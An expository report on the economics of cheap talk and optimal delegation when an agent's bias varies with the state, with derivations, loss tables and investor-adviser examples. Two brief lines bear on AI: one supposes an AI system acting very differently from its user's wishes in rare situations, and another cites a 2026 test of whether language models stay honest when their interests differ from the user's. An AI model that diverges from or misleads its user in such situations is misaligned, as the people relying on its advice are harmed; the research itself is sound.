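# State-dependent bias in cheap talk and optimal delegation

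## The basic model and the example used throughout

In economics, a principal has the authority to make a decision, and an agent is a better-informed party who advises her or decides on her behalf. Examples include an investor and a financial adviser, a minister and a policy expert, and a chief executive and a middle manager. The principal and the agent may not want quite the same thing. The principal can ask the agent for advice and then make the decision herself, or she can let the agent decide, with or without limits on what he may choose.

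Economists worked out the basic theory of cheap talk and delegation in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Their leading case was an agent who wants a little more than the principal does, by the same amount in every situation. Many real disagreements vary with the situation, which economists call state-dependent bias. An adviser may agree with clients about ordinary savings but disagree with them sharply about one product that carries a large commission. An AI system may do what its user wants in nearly every situation and something very different in a few.

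### Ideal actions, bias and loss

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) set out the standard model with an investor who must decide how much money to put into a fund. The right amount depends on the state, θ, which stands for facts that her adviser knows and she does not. The investor's ideal action, y_P(θ), is the amount she would choose if she knew the state. The adviser's ideal action, y_A(θ), is the amount the adviser would most like her to invest. The bias is the difference, b(θ) = y_A(θ) − y_P(θ). The simplest way to measure the state is by the investor's ideal amount, so that y_P(θ) = θ.

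Ottaviani gives the adviser two motives. Good advice brings repeat custom and a good reputation, and the firms that sell the fund pay a commission on what the client invests. Suppose that bad advice reduces the adviser's payoff by (a − θ)², where a is the amount the client invests, and that the commission is 2b per unit. The adviser then wants to maximize 2ba − (a − θ)², and so prefers a = θ + b. With a flat commission, the bias is constant because the adviser wants the client to invest b more than she should in every state. If the commission rate varies with market conditions, the bias depends on the state.

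The principal's loss is the expected squared distance between the action and her ideal action. If she does not know the state, her best action is the average of her ideal actions over the states she still thinks possible, and her loss is the variance of her ideal action over those states. Squaring makes large errors count disproportionately. Missing the ideal by 2 gives a loss of 4, which is 400 times the loss from missing it by 0.1.

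The standard model has no payments, so the investor cannot pay more for one recommendation than for another. It also takes the agent's knowledge as given. Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from Bias*, drop the second assumption and make the agent work to learn the state. In their model, the principal sometimes prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because she can then rule out the action an ignorant agent would favour without ruling out the one she would favour herself. The rest of this report assumes that the agent already knows the state.

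### Advice and menus

Cheap talk is advice that does not itself affect the agent's payoff and that the principal cannot verify. The agent sees the state and sends a message, and the principal reads it and takes the action that then looks best to her. Wolitzky (2024) emphasizes in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides on cheap talk, that the principal cannot commit in advance to a rule that turns messages into actions. In an equilibrium, the agent chooses messages optimally given how the principal interprets them, and she interprets them correctly given how the agent chooses them.

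A babbling equilibrium always exists, in which the messages carry no information and the principal ignores them. If the two parties want the same thing in every state, there is also an equilibrium in which the agent reveals the state exactly. If one party's gain is always the other's loss, no equilibrium does better than babbling.

Under delegation, the principal commits to a menu, which is a set of actions, and the agent observes the state and picks the action it likes best from that set. The menu can contain every action, which lets the agent choose freely, or only one, which means the principal decides without the agent. Between these extremes, she can impose a cap (no action above a certain level), a floor (no action below a certain level) or a gap (no action within some middle range). Offering a menu without gaps is called interval delegation.

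Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, illustrate delegation with a courtroom. Many people believe that juries are too keen to reach a verdict and will settle on a lesser charge when the evidence for the serious one is unclear. The judge cannot weigh the evidence for the jurors, but the judge's instructions limit which verdicts they can return. A juror who thinks that the defendant may have committed murder, but certainly did not commit manslaughter, is not allowed to convict of manslaughter as a compromise. The judge is the principal, the jury is the agent, and the permitted verdicts are the menu.

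Anesi and Seidmann also point out that delegation differs from cheap talk only in that the principal moves first and commits to what she will do after each message. The best menu is therefore never worse for her than advice. She can always list the actions she would have taken after each piece of advice, and the agent will choose from the list as it would have chosen its message. But a badly chosen menu can be worse for her than advice, and this is sometimes true of a menu with no limits.

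### Advice with a constant bias

In the benchmark model, the state θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The principal wants the action to equal θ, and the agent wants it to equal θ + b, where b is positive and the same in every state.

Full honesty is not an equilibrium, however small b is. If the investor took every report at face value, an adviser who saw state 0 would report b, and she would invest the amount the adviser wanted. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium the adviser divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval the state lies in.

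To see why, take two messages that lead the principal to actions a and a′, with a < a′. The agent prefers whichever action is nearer to θ + b, so it sends the first message when θ + b is below the midpoint of a and a′, and the second when it is above. The states in which the agent sends a given message therefore form an interval. At the border x between two neighbouring intervals, x + b equals the midpoint. Since a is an average of states below x, the midpoint is more than b above a, and so a′ is more than 2b above a. Only finitely many actions spaced this far apart can fit between 0 and 1.

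With a uniform state, the principal answers each message with the middle of its interval. Writing the intervals' borders as x₀ = 0, x₁, x₂ and so on up to 1, the agent's indifference at each border gives

x_{i+1} − x_i = (x_i − x_{i−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length L and there are N of them, the lengths add up to NL + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. L can be positive only if

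2N(N−1)b < 1,

and this is the limit on the number of messages. With b = 0.1 the largest possible N is 2. The lowest interval then runs from 0 to 0.3 and the other from 0.3 to 1, and the principal takes action 0.15 or 0.65. An agent in state 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

The loss within an interval is its length cubed, divided by 12. Summing over the N intervals gives a total of

1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

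The first term is the principal's loss if the N intervals were equally long. The second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. The agent's messages are vaguest in high states because the intervals there are longest. (Ottaviani's draft omits the square on N in the first term.)

The same bias allows several equilibria, one for each N up to the limit. Economists usually study the one with the most messages. With squared losses and a constant bias, both parties prefer it, and Wolitzky reviews further support from Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008). An equilibrium passes their test if an agent in the lowest state would not gain by proving that the state is the lowest. In the uniform case, only the equilibrium with the most messages passes. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof,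 supplies a correct proof, and confirms the theorem.

The results depend partly on the states lying close together, so that the agent can always exaggerate by a little. Wolitzky's slides include a case with only four states: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If b is 3/16, an agent in state 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the resulting action is 1/16 from the agent's ideal, while the action after an honest report is 3/16 from it. If b is below 1/8, even the smallest exaggeration leaves the action further from the agent's ideal than the truth would, so the agent tells the truth.

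The other feature is a principal who sees through exaggeration. Ottaviani also studied an adviser who faces a mix of clients, where a share p reason strategically and the rest follow advice literally. As long as some clients are trusting, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser recommends θ + b/(1−p). The strategic clients subtract the inflation and learn the state exactly, while the trusting ones lose (b/(1−p))². With b = 0.1 and one trusting client in ten, the adviser inflates every recommendation by 1. Each trusting client loses 1, and the average loss across all clients is 0.1, about three times the average loss when everyone is strategic.

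### Delegation with a constant bias

Bengt Holmström posed the delegation problem in 1977 and solved it for the same uniform benchmark. If the agent chooses freely, it always takes the action θ + b, and the principal loses b². She can do better by capping the agent's action, and the best cap is 1 − b.

A cap c binds in the states above c − b, where the agent takes c. Moving the cap slightly changes the action only in those states, so the best cap is the average of the principal's ideal actions over them, which is (c − b + 1)/2. Setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b. In the states below 1 − 2b, the agent still takes its own ideal action and the principal loses b². Above that point the agent takes 1 − b, which is too high for the principal in some states and too low in others. The principal's total loss is b² − 4b³/3. Ball and Gao state that the cap should equal the principal's average ideal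 action over the states in which it binds, a condition that also covers a bias that varies, provided that the best menu is an interval below a cap.

A floor would not help, because it would raise the actions of an agent who already aims too high. A gap does not help either. If the principal removes a middle range of width w, agents whose ideal actions lie in its lower half move down to its lower edge, and those in its upper half move up to its upper edge. These movements cancel on average, so the gap does not reduce the average bias, and the variation it creates adds w³/12 to her loss. The cancellation depends on a uniform continuum of states. With a finite number of evenly spaced states and the same constant bias, Anesi and Seidmann found that the best menu omits some intermediate actions whenever it leaves the agent any choice. For some biases it even contains an action higher than any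 the principal would ever want.

### Which arrangement is better

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that the principal does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

Ottaviani showed that, in the uniform benchmark, letting the agent choose freely is better for the principal than relying on the agent's advice whenever that advice conveys any information. The formulas above give the following losses.

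| Constant bias b | Most messages N | Loss with advice | Loss if the agent chooses freely | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

Advice does poorly at small biases because the agent's vagueness adds much more to the principal's loss than the bias itself does. For small b, the loss is roughly b/3 from advice and b² from free choice. From b = 0.25 upwards, the agent can convey nothing, so the principal knows only that the state is uniform and has a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833. Free choice still does better until b reaches about 0.29. A cap keeps delegation worthwhile up to b = 0.5, where the menu shrinks to the single action 0.5.

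### When the bias varies with the state

The bias can vary in size across states and keep the same sign. For example, an adviser whose commission rate rises with the market always wants the client to invest too much, and the excess is largest in good times. The bias can also change sign, so that the agent wants a higher action than the principal in some states and a lower one in others. If both ideal actions change smoothly with the state, they coincide at some state in between, called a state of agreement.

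Responsiveness is a separate property that measures how much each party's ideal action changes with the state. An over-responsive agent's ideal action changes more than the principal's, such as an excitable adviser who wants to buy heavily on good news and sell heavily on bad. An under-responsive agent's ideal action changes less, such as a cautious adviser who wants to stay close to the usual amount whatever the news.

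The table gives one example of each pattern. In each, the principal's ideal action is θ and the state is again uniform between 0 and 1.

| Pattern | Agent's ideal action y_A(θ) | Bias b(θ) | State of agreement | Loss if the agent chooses freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | θ + 0.1 | 0.1 | none | 0.0100 |
| Changing size, same sign | 1.2θ + 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.2θ | none | 0.0433 |
| Changing sign, over-responsive agent | 1.5θ − 0.25 | 0.5(θ − 0.5) | θ = 0.5 | 0.0208 |
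| Changing sign, under-responsive agent | 0.5θ + 0.25 | −0.5(θ − 0.5) | θ = 0.5 | 0.0208 |

The patterns can overlap. For example, an agent who wants 1.2θ + 0.1 has a bias whose size varies with θ and is also over-responsive, since 1.2 is more than 1. The two agents whose bias changes sign have an average bias of zero, but when the principal lets them choose freely, each causes her twice the expected loss of an agent with a constant bias of 0.1. The two losses are equal because, in that case, her loss depends on the size of the disagreement, not its direction. Direction matters when she takes advice or restricts the menu.

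In the benchmark, the number of messages is limited because actions must be at least 2b apart. This argument fails wherever a varying bias shrinks to zero, so advice can be much finer near a state of agreement. With a varying bias, the best menu also need not be an interval. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, characterized the best menu for any bias that varies continuously with the state.

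### The running example

In the running example, the state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an action can be any number. The two parties have the same ideal action in 95% of cases, the ordinary states. In the other 5%, the rare states, their ideal actions differ by 2, which is twice the full range of ideal actions in the ordinary states. The example has three versions, which differ in whose ideal action shifts and in what distinguishes the rare states.

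In the overreaction version, the principal always wants θ. The agent wants θ when the state is at most 0.95 and θ + 2 when it is higher. In the investor example, a bonus tempts the adviser to push for an enormous purchase whenever the market is in its top 5%.

In the underreaction version, the agent always wants θ. The principal wants θ when θ is at most 0.95 and θ + 2 when it is higher. In the example, the best market conditions do justify an enormous purchase, but the adviser still wants to follow the usual rule.

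In the indistinguishable version, the agent again always wants θ, but the rare states can now occur at any value of θ, not just the highest ones. An event with probability 0.05, unrelated to θ, makes the principal want θ + 2, and only the agent sees whether it has happened. For example, an unpublicised change in the fund's terms could make a far larger holding worthwhile for the client without changing what the adviser wants. The state therefore consists of the value of θ and whether the event has occurred.

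| Version | Rare states | Principal's ideal action there | Agent's ideal action there | Bias there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction | θ above 0.95 | θ | θ + 2 | +2 |
| Underreaction | θ above 0.95 | θ + 2 | θ | −2 |
| Indistinguishable | an event independent of θ, probability 0.05 | θ + 2 | θ | −2 |

Suppose that the principal lets the agent decide freely. In the ordinary states the agent takes the action that she would have taken, and she loses nothing. In the rare states the action misses her ideal by 2, and she loses 4. Her expected loss is

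0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 2² = 0.2

in all three versions.

A loss of 0.2 is large for an agent who is right nineteen times out of twenty. The average size of the disagreement is only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and a constant bias of 0.1 would give the principal a loss of 0.01. Concentrating the same average disagreement in one case in twenty makes the loss twenty times as large. To produce a loss of 0.2, a constant bias would have to be about 0.45, close to the point where delegation stops being worthwhile in the uniform benchmark.

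The factor of twenty comes entirely from squaring. If the principal's loss were the plain distance between the action and her ideal, it would be 0.1 with either agent. Squared loss is the convention because it makes the mathematics tractable, and it suits decisions in which one huge error does more harm than many small ones. For other decisions, 0.2 overstates the harm from rare disagreement. Squared loss also depends more on the size of the disagreement than on its frequency. Halving the gap from 2 to 1 reduces the loss to 0.05, the same as making the rare states a quarter as likely.

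In the overreaction version, the agent's free choices lie between 0 and 0.95 in ordinary states and between 2.95 and 3 in rare ones. In the underreaction version, they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the top twentieth of that range comes from rare states. In the indistinguishable version, they are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, but at every point in the range one choice in twenty comes from a rare state.

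## Advice when disagreement depends on the situation

An agent exactly on the border between two messages must like the two resulting actions equally well. This condition fixed the borders under a constant bias, and it also determines what an agent can convey when the bias is a function b(θ).

### How long each message's interval is

Take the uniform benchmark again, but let the agent want θ + b(θ), which rises with θ. The principal still answers each message with the middle of its interval, so the agent at the border x_i is indifferent when

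x_i + b(x_i) = (x_{i−1} + 2x_i + x_{i+1})/4.

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

x_{i+1} − x_i = (x_i − x_{i−1}) + 4b(x_i).

Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias at their shared border, so intervals get longer as the state rises where the bias is positive and shorter where it is negative. An interval's length therefore depends on the biases at all the borders below it, and much less on the bias inside it. Messages are often, but not always, coarse where the bias is large.

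The agent from the earlier table that wants 1.2θ + 0.1 has a bias that rises from 0.1 in the lowest state to 0.3 in the highest. With two messages, the border x between them must satisfy 1 = 2x + 4(0.1 + 0.2x), so x is 0.214. The principal takes action 0.107 after the low message and 0.607 after the high one, and her expected loss is 0.0412. No equilibrium has three distinct messages.

If the bias instead falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the agent wants 0.8θ + 0.3. The border would have to satisfy 1 = 2x + 4(0.3 − 0.2x), which has no solution between 0 and 1, so babbling is the only equilibrium and the principal's loss is 0.0833. The two agents disagree with her by the same amounts equally often, but the second disagrees most in the low states, where an agent with an upward bias has to be most precise to convey anything. An agent with a constant bias of 0.2 gives a loss in between, 0.0608.

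The principal's loss from letting the first of these agents choose freely is 0.0433, slightly more than the 0.0412 from its two-message advice. In the uniform benchmark, by contrast, free choice is better for the principal whenever advice conveys any information.

Disagreement can also vary with something both parties see, which is a much easier case. In *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026), the principal wants ω + α_R·x and the agent wants ω + α_S·x, where only the agent knows ω but both know x. The conflict grows with x but is constant for any given x, so the constant-bias formulas apply at each value of x. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) takes the same approach, with a public report before the advice. As the expected conflict after the report rises past 1/24, 1/12 and 1/4, the agent loses its fourth, third and second message in turn.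 An investor who knows the adviser's commission rate this month is in this position. The rest of this section concerns an investor who does not know the rate, and whose adviser's message about the market also carries information about how far to trust the adviser.

### One-signed bias and Condition M

Crawford and Sobel proved their main theorem for a bias that can vary with the state, without requiring a uniform state or squared losses. They assumed that each party has a single best action in every state, that higher states make higher actions more attractive to both, and that the two ideal actions never coincide. Since the ideal actions vary continuously with the state, the last assumption means that the bias has the same sign in every state and never gets arbitrarily close to zero. Because the bias stays away from zero, the equilibrium actions are at least a minimum distance apart. The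 number of messages in equilibrium therefore has a maximum, N*, and at least one equilibrium exists for every number from 1 to N*.

There may be several equilibria with the same number of messages, and they may differ in how much they convey. Crawford and Sobel added an assumption, Condition M, to rule this out. With x₀ fixed at 0, the choice of the first border x₁ determines x₂, x₃ and the rest through the indifference condition. Condition M requires that a higher x₁ always leads to higher values of all the later borders. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) calls this the regularity condition and states that it guarantees exactly one equilibrium outcome for each number of messages, with both parties' expected payoffs rising with that number.

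With a uniform state and squared losses, Condition M holds if the bias b(θ) never falls as θ rises. A higher first border lengthens the first interval, and the bias at each later border is at least as large as before, so no later interval gets shorter. If the bias falls as θ rises, the bias at later borders is smaller than before, which tends to shorten later intervals, and the condition can fail.

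### When the bias changes sign

Crawford and Sobel's theorem does not cover an agent who wants more than the principal in some states and less in others. Sidartha Gordon extended the analysis to such agents in 2010, and *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon 2011) summarizes the result. For any bias, the possible numbers of messages are either all whole numbers up to a maximum or all whole numbers. Every number is possible if the bias is outward, which means that the agent wants a lower action than the principal in the lowest state and a higher one in the highest. An over-responsive agent who agrees with the principal in some state within the range has an outward bias. An under-responsive one has an inward bias, since it wants more than the principal in the lowest state and less in the highest.

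The difference equation shows why this matters. Infinitely many messages can fit only if their intervals become very short somewhere, and the equilibrium actions can crowd together only where the bias is zero. Suppose they crowd around a state of agreement. The intervals must then grow in both directions away from that state to reach the ends of the range, which requires a positive bias above it and a negative bias below it. An over-responsive agent has these biases. With an under-responsive agent, the intervals shrink in both directions, so intervals that start very short near the state of agreement cannot reach the ends of the range.

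Two agents with mirror-image preferences show how much this changes. One wants 1.2θ − 0.1 and the other wants 0.8θ + 0.1. Both agree with the principal at θ = 0.5, and in every state both are the same distance from her ideal action. Write u for θ − 0.5. For the over-responsive agent the bias is 0.2u, and the difference equation becomes

u_{i+1} = 2.8u_i − u_{i−1}.

This equation holds when each border is 2.38 times as far from 0.5 as the next one inwards, because 2.38 + 1/2.38 = 2.8. The borders are then at 1, 0.710, 0.588, 0.537 and so on, with mirror images at 0, 0.290, 0.412 and 0.463. The agent describes states near 0.5 arbitrarily finely and extreme states coarsely. It never reveals every state exactly, because the outermost intervals are 0.29 long however many messages there are in the middle.

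For the under-responsive agent the bias is −0.2u, and the equation is

u_{i+1} = 1.2u_i − u_{i−1}.

With three messages, the borders are at 0.273 and 0.727, so the middle message, which covers the state where the two parties agree, is the vaguest. With four, they are at 0.083, 0.5 and 0.917. No equilibrium has five messages. The principal's losses are as follows.

| Number of messages | Over-responsive agent (1.2θ − 0.1) | Under-responsive agent (0.8θ + 0.1) |
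|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| 3 | 0.0099 | 0.0112 |
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0122 |
| 5 | 0.0052 | not possible |
| Unlimited | 0.0044 | not possible |
| *Agent chooses freely* | *0.0033* | *0.0033* |

The principal's loss under the best advice is two and a half times as large with the under-responsive agent as with the over-responsive one, although her loss is the same with either if she lets the agent choose freely.

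The last column also shows that the principal does worse with four messages than with three. Condition M fails here, because raising the first border from 0.083 to 0.100 lowers the fourth from 1 to 0.989 under the difference equation. The extra message doesn't help because the two end messages cover only short intervals of states, while the middle of the range has two intervals of length 0.417 instead of one of length 0.455.

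For the over-responsive agent there is a simple general formula. Let the agent's ideal action move k times as fast as the principal's, with agreement at 0.5 and k greater than 1. The interval lengths form a geometric series on each side of 0.5, and adding up their cubes gives a loss from the best advice of

(k − 1) / (12(4k − 1)).

If the agent chooses freely, the principal's loss is (k − 1)²/12, which equals her loss from taking advice when k = 1.25. She does better to let the agent decide when k is below 1.25 and to take advice when it is above. For the agent with k = 1.5 in the earlier table, the loss is 0.0083 with advice and 0.0208 with free choice. However large k becomes, the loss from advice stays below 1/48, or 0.0208, because even an agent with a very large k can credibly say whether the state is above or below 0.5.

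An under-responsive agent may prefer not to inform the principal at all. With squared losses, the agent's expected loss is k²/12 + (1 − 2k)V, where V is the variance of the principal's action. Better information makes her action vary more, which helps the agent if k is above one half and hurts it if k is below. Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, credits Melumad and Shibano with showing in 1991 that communication can leave the agent worse off when a linear bias is strong enough. The under-responsive agent in the earlier table has k = 0.5, so better information neither helps nor hurts it. Any state can be the border between its two messages, and the principal's loss is at least 0.0208.

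Munif, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study electricity supply in *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* and find an outward bias. Households, or the software that manages their appliances, report how urgently they need power, and an aggregator decides how much each one gets. A household weighs the power against the tariff, while the aggregator weighs it against the cost to the grid, which rises with total use. The aggregator's ideal allocation therefore responds less to the household's need than the household's own does. The two agree about a household for which the tariff equals the marginal cost of the power it wants. If such a household is among the possible types, the number of messages is unlimited. If the tariff is too high or too low for any possible household to meet this condition, the bias has the same sign for every household and the number of messages is finite.

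The aggregator can therefore improve the reports by choosing a good tariff before households send them. The model treats payments between households and the aggregator as internal transfers that cancel out, so the tariff affects welfare only through what households are willing to reveal. Munif and colleagues also caution against judging the reports by the number of messages. The aggregator cares about the uncertainty that remains after the reports, and infinitely many messages clustered around one type can leave a lot of uncertainty among other types.

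### Small biases and a map of precision

Exact solutions are rarely available once the bias is neither constant nor linear. Dilmé found an approximation that works for any shape of bias, provided that the bias is small. It comes from the difference equation. If ℓ is the length of the interval around θ, the next interval is longer by 4b(θ), so the square of the length increases by about 2ℓ × 4b(θ) = 8b(θ)ℓ. That increase happens over a distance ℓ. Per unit of the state, the squared length therefore rises at the rate

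d(ℓ²)/dθ = 8b(θ).

Between two states, the squared length changes by 8 times the integral of the bias. Finding the length at every state also requires knowing it at one state. In the best equilibrium, the length is approximately zero at what Dilmé calls the communicable state. This can only be the lowest state, the highest state, or a state of agreement around which the agent is over-responsive. With a constant positive bias b, it is the lowest state, so ℓ² = 8bθ. The principal's loss is the average of ℓ²/12, which equals the b/3 found earlier. With an under-responsive agent, messages are coarsest at the state of agreement.

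An over-responsive agent's ideal action moves 1 + κ times as fast as the principal's, and an under-responsive agent's moves 1 − κ times as fast. If both agree with the principal at 0.5, the approximate loss is κ/36 with the over-responsive agent and κ/18, twice as much, with the under-responsive agent. When κ = 0.2, the approximate losses are 0.0056 and 0.0111, and the exact losses are 0.0044 and 0.0112. The approximation is less accurate for the over-responsive agent because a bias of 20% of the distance from the centre is not very small.

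Dilmé also allowed some states to be more likely than others. If higher states are more likely, the principal's best action within each interval lies above its middle. This offsets part of an upward bias in the agent, so messages in high states become finer. If higher states are less likely, her best action lies below the middle and the effective conflict is larger.

Crawford and Sobel concluded that advice conveys more when the two parties' preferences are closer. Dilmé showed that this can fail if the preferences become closer only in some states. His example is a central bank that advises the private sector. The private sector wants its investment to match current conditions, θ, while the bank also cares about a long-term goal, g. The bank's preferred investment can be written simply as (1 − w)θ + wg, where w is the weight it puts on the goal, so its bias is w(g − θ). The bank wants more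 investment than the private sector when conditions are below the goal and less when they are above it, which makes it under-responsive to conditions.

When the goal is 0.6 and w is 0.1, the communicable state is 0, the intervals lengthen up to 0.6 and shorten after it, and the approximate loss is 0.0089. Appointing a new governor who disagrees with the private sector half as much in states above 0.6, and the same amount below, raises the loss to 0.0092. Messages about low states don't change, but the intervals above 0.6 shorten at half the old rate, so every message about a high state is vaguer. Appointing one who is instead half as biased in the low states lowers the loss to 0.0041, because the intervals grow less before 0.6 and those after it start out shorter.

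Reducing the bias in states below 0.6 improves advice only until that bias falls to about four-ninths of its original size. At that point the communicable state jumps from 0 to 1, and further reductions make the messages about low states worse. For an over-responsive agent, reducing the bias in any set of states never makes advice less precise. Reducing the bias by the same proportion in every state also always helps.

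Jeremy Stein applied cheap talk to central banking in 1989. In his model, the Federal Reserve cannot credibly announce an exact target because it would be tempted to misstate the target to move the markets, but it can credibly announce a range. Dilmé cites Stein's model as an example of a central bank with a reason to downplay what it knows.

Suppose a firm assigns two workers to a project, one to find out how much effort would be best and the other to decide how much both will make. Both dislike effort, but one dislikes it less. Both are better off if this more efficient worker is the adviser. The bias is then positive, starting at zero in the lowest state and growing with the state. If the roles are swapped, the bias in each state has the same size but the opposite sign, and the messages are finest at the top of the range, where the two disagree most. By the approximation, the loss is half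 as large when the more efficient worker advises.

The approximation also extends the comparison between advice and free choice to biases of any shape. When the bias is small in every state, the loss from advice is proportional to the size of the bias, and the loss from free choice is proportional to its square. Free choice therefore gives the smaller loss when the bias is small enough, and the agent also prefers it.

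### Divisions of a firm and experts who choose what to learn

Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek found an outward bias inside firms in 2008. Each of two divisions has a manager who knows the local conditions, θ, which are uniform around an average of zero. The firm wants each division's decision to suit its own conditions and also to fit with the other division's decision. Headquarters cares about both divisions equally, while each manager puts a weight λ, between one half and one, on the profits of his own. If δ measures the importance of coordination, a manager reporting to headquarters would like it to believe that his conditions differ from their true value by

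b(θ) = θ(2λ − 1)δ/(λ + δ).

The bias is zero when conditions are average and grows in proportion to their distance from average in either direction. A manager with unusually strong demand wants headquarters to think it is even stronger, because headquarters will sacrifice some local fit for coordination. When λ and δ are both 1, b(θ) is θ/2, the same bias as the agent with k = 1.5 above, and the reports leave headquarters with a tenth of its original uncertainty about θ. A greater need for coordination raises δ and makes the reports less informative.

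Deimen and Szalay (2016), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, conclude that headquarters should keep control when the managers are strongly biased, because letting them decide is then worse than deciding with no information, while their reports always have some value. As the bias falls, delegation improves faster than communication does and eventually becomes the better choice. In Dessein's constant-bias model, advice is never both informative and better than delegation.

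Deimen and Szalay examine bias that depends on what the expert has chosen to study. The principal wants the action to match one unknown quantity, ω, and the expert wants it to match another, η. The two are positively but not perfectly correlated. The expert decides how precisely to investigate each. The principal sees that choice but not the findings, and she cannot write a contract based on that choice.

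Suppose the expert studies only η. News that raises his ideal action by one unit raises the principal's by less, because η predicts ω only imperfectly. If η and ω have equal variance and correlation ρ, her ideal action rises by ρ. From her point of view the expert overreacts, with a bias of (1 − ρ) times the size of his preferred action, and she rightly discounts his reports. If he studied only ω, her ideal action would respond more than his, and he would be reluctant to tell her what he found.

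When the expert also makes the decision, he is free to study only η. When he must persuade the principal, selfish research makes his reports less credible. In the model, this loss of credibility exactly offsets the greater usefulness of selfish information to him, so he is content to study both quantities in a balance that leaves the two parties equally responsive to the news. The bias then disappears, and communication beats delegation however weak the positive correlation. The exact offset depends on Deimen and Szalay's assumption of a Laplace distribution, but the result requires only that the loss of credibility be at least as large as the gain in usefulness. They add that if the expert has unbalanced information for some other reason, the trade-off from the divisional firm returns.

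### Which equilibrium to expect

Every figure above for the best advice assumes that the two parties play the best of the several equilibria. The usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria in signalling games restrict what the principal can believe after an unexpected message. Gordon points out that these methods rule out nothing in cheap talk, because any equilibrium outcome can arise with every message in use. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes a newer criterion and reports that it, too, fails to single out the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model.

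Gordon, Kartik and colleagues assumed that messages have an order, that a higher state never leads the agent to send a lower message, and that a higher message never leads the principal to take a lower action. These assumptions give unused messages a meaning. Suppose that the bias is a constant 0.05, that the available messages are "low", "middle" and "high", and that the agent always sends "middle". The principal must read "low" as coming from state 0 and "high" as coming from state 1, so she would respond to "low" with action 0, to "middle" with 0.5 and to "high" with 1. An agent in state 0.1 wants action 0.15, which is closer to 0 than to 0.5, so he switches to "low" and the babbling equilibrium breaks down.

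The two-message equilibrium also unravels if a third message is available. Its actions are 0.2 and 0.7, and an agent in state 0, who wants 0.05, would rather send the unused low message and get 0. If each party repeatedly adjusts to what the other last did, play converges to the three-message equilibrium, with borders at 0.133 and 0.467, from any starting point that respects the order. Repeatedly deleting strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse leads to the same equilibrium. Both results hold generally for a bias that has only one sign, under Condition M. If the language has more messages than the equilibrium needs, an agent with an upward bias ends up using only the highest ones, as when salesmen speak in superlatives.

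A different reason for using the finest equilibrium applies to tests of actual advisers. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which tests whether language models stay honest when their stated interests differ from the user's, compares each model with this equilibrium, the most informative one. A model that conveys less may be playing a coarser equilibrium or communicating badly. A model that distinguishes more states than the finest equilibrium allows is telling the user more than a strategic adviser would.

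These arguments are less settled when the bias changes sign. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues found that, with an outward bias, repeated deletion can leave every available message in use, however many there are. Babbling does not survive, and the number of messages limits the precision of the advice. In earlier work on adjustment, Gordon found that no equilibrium with finitely many messages is stable in this case, meaning that adjustment after a small disturbance does not lead back to it. He did not define stability for equilibria with infinitely many messages.

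With an inward bias, it is unclear which state's agent nobody wants to be mistaken for. The test that Wolitzky reviewed is whether an agent in the lowest state would gain by proving it, but here the test could equally be applied to the highest state. Gordon showed that, when there is at most one equilibrium for each number of messages, a stable equilibrium has either the largest possible number or one fewer. If the game is symmetric around the middle state, it has one fewer. For the agent that wants 0.8θ + 0.1, three messages are therefore stable and four are not, and both the agent and the principal are better off with three than with four.

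## Optimal delegation when disagreement depends on the situation

An agent's choice from a menu depends only on the agent's own ideal action, whereas what the agent can convey through advice depends on the bias at the borders between messages. If the agent's ideal action is the same in two states, the agent makes the same choice from the menu in both, however much the principal's ideal action differs between them.

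### The matched ideal

The matched ideal, d(m), is the principal's average ideal action over all the states in which the agent's ideal action is m. If only one state leads to a given m, d(m) is her ideal action in that state. For example, the agent whose ideal is 0.8θ + 0.1 wants 0.9 only when θ is 1, so d(0.9) = 1. In the indistinguishable version of the running example, an agent who wants 0.4 is usually in an ordinary state, where the principal also wants 0.4, but one time in twenty he is in a rare state where she wants 2.4, so d(0.4) = 0.5.

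If the agent takes action a, the principal's expected loss splits into two parts:

E[(a − y_P)²] = E[(a − d(m))²] + E[(y_P − d(m))²].

The last part is the spread of her ideal actions among states that share the same m. No menu can reduce it, because no menu can make the agent act differently in those states. She can therefore compare menus as if her ideal action were d(m). All she needs to know about the conflict is d(m) and how often each m occurs. Let F(m) be the share of cases in which the agent's ideal is m or lower, and f(m) the density at m.

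The slope of d also shows how responsive the agent is. If the agent's ideal moves k times as fast as the principal's, d has slope 1/k, so the slope is below 1 for an over-responsive agent and above 1 for an under-responsive one.

### Backward and forward bias

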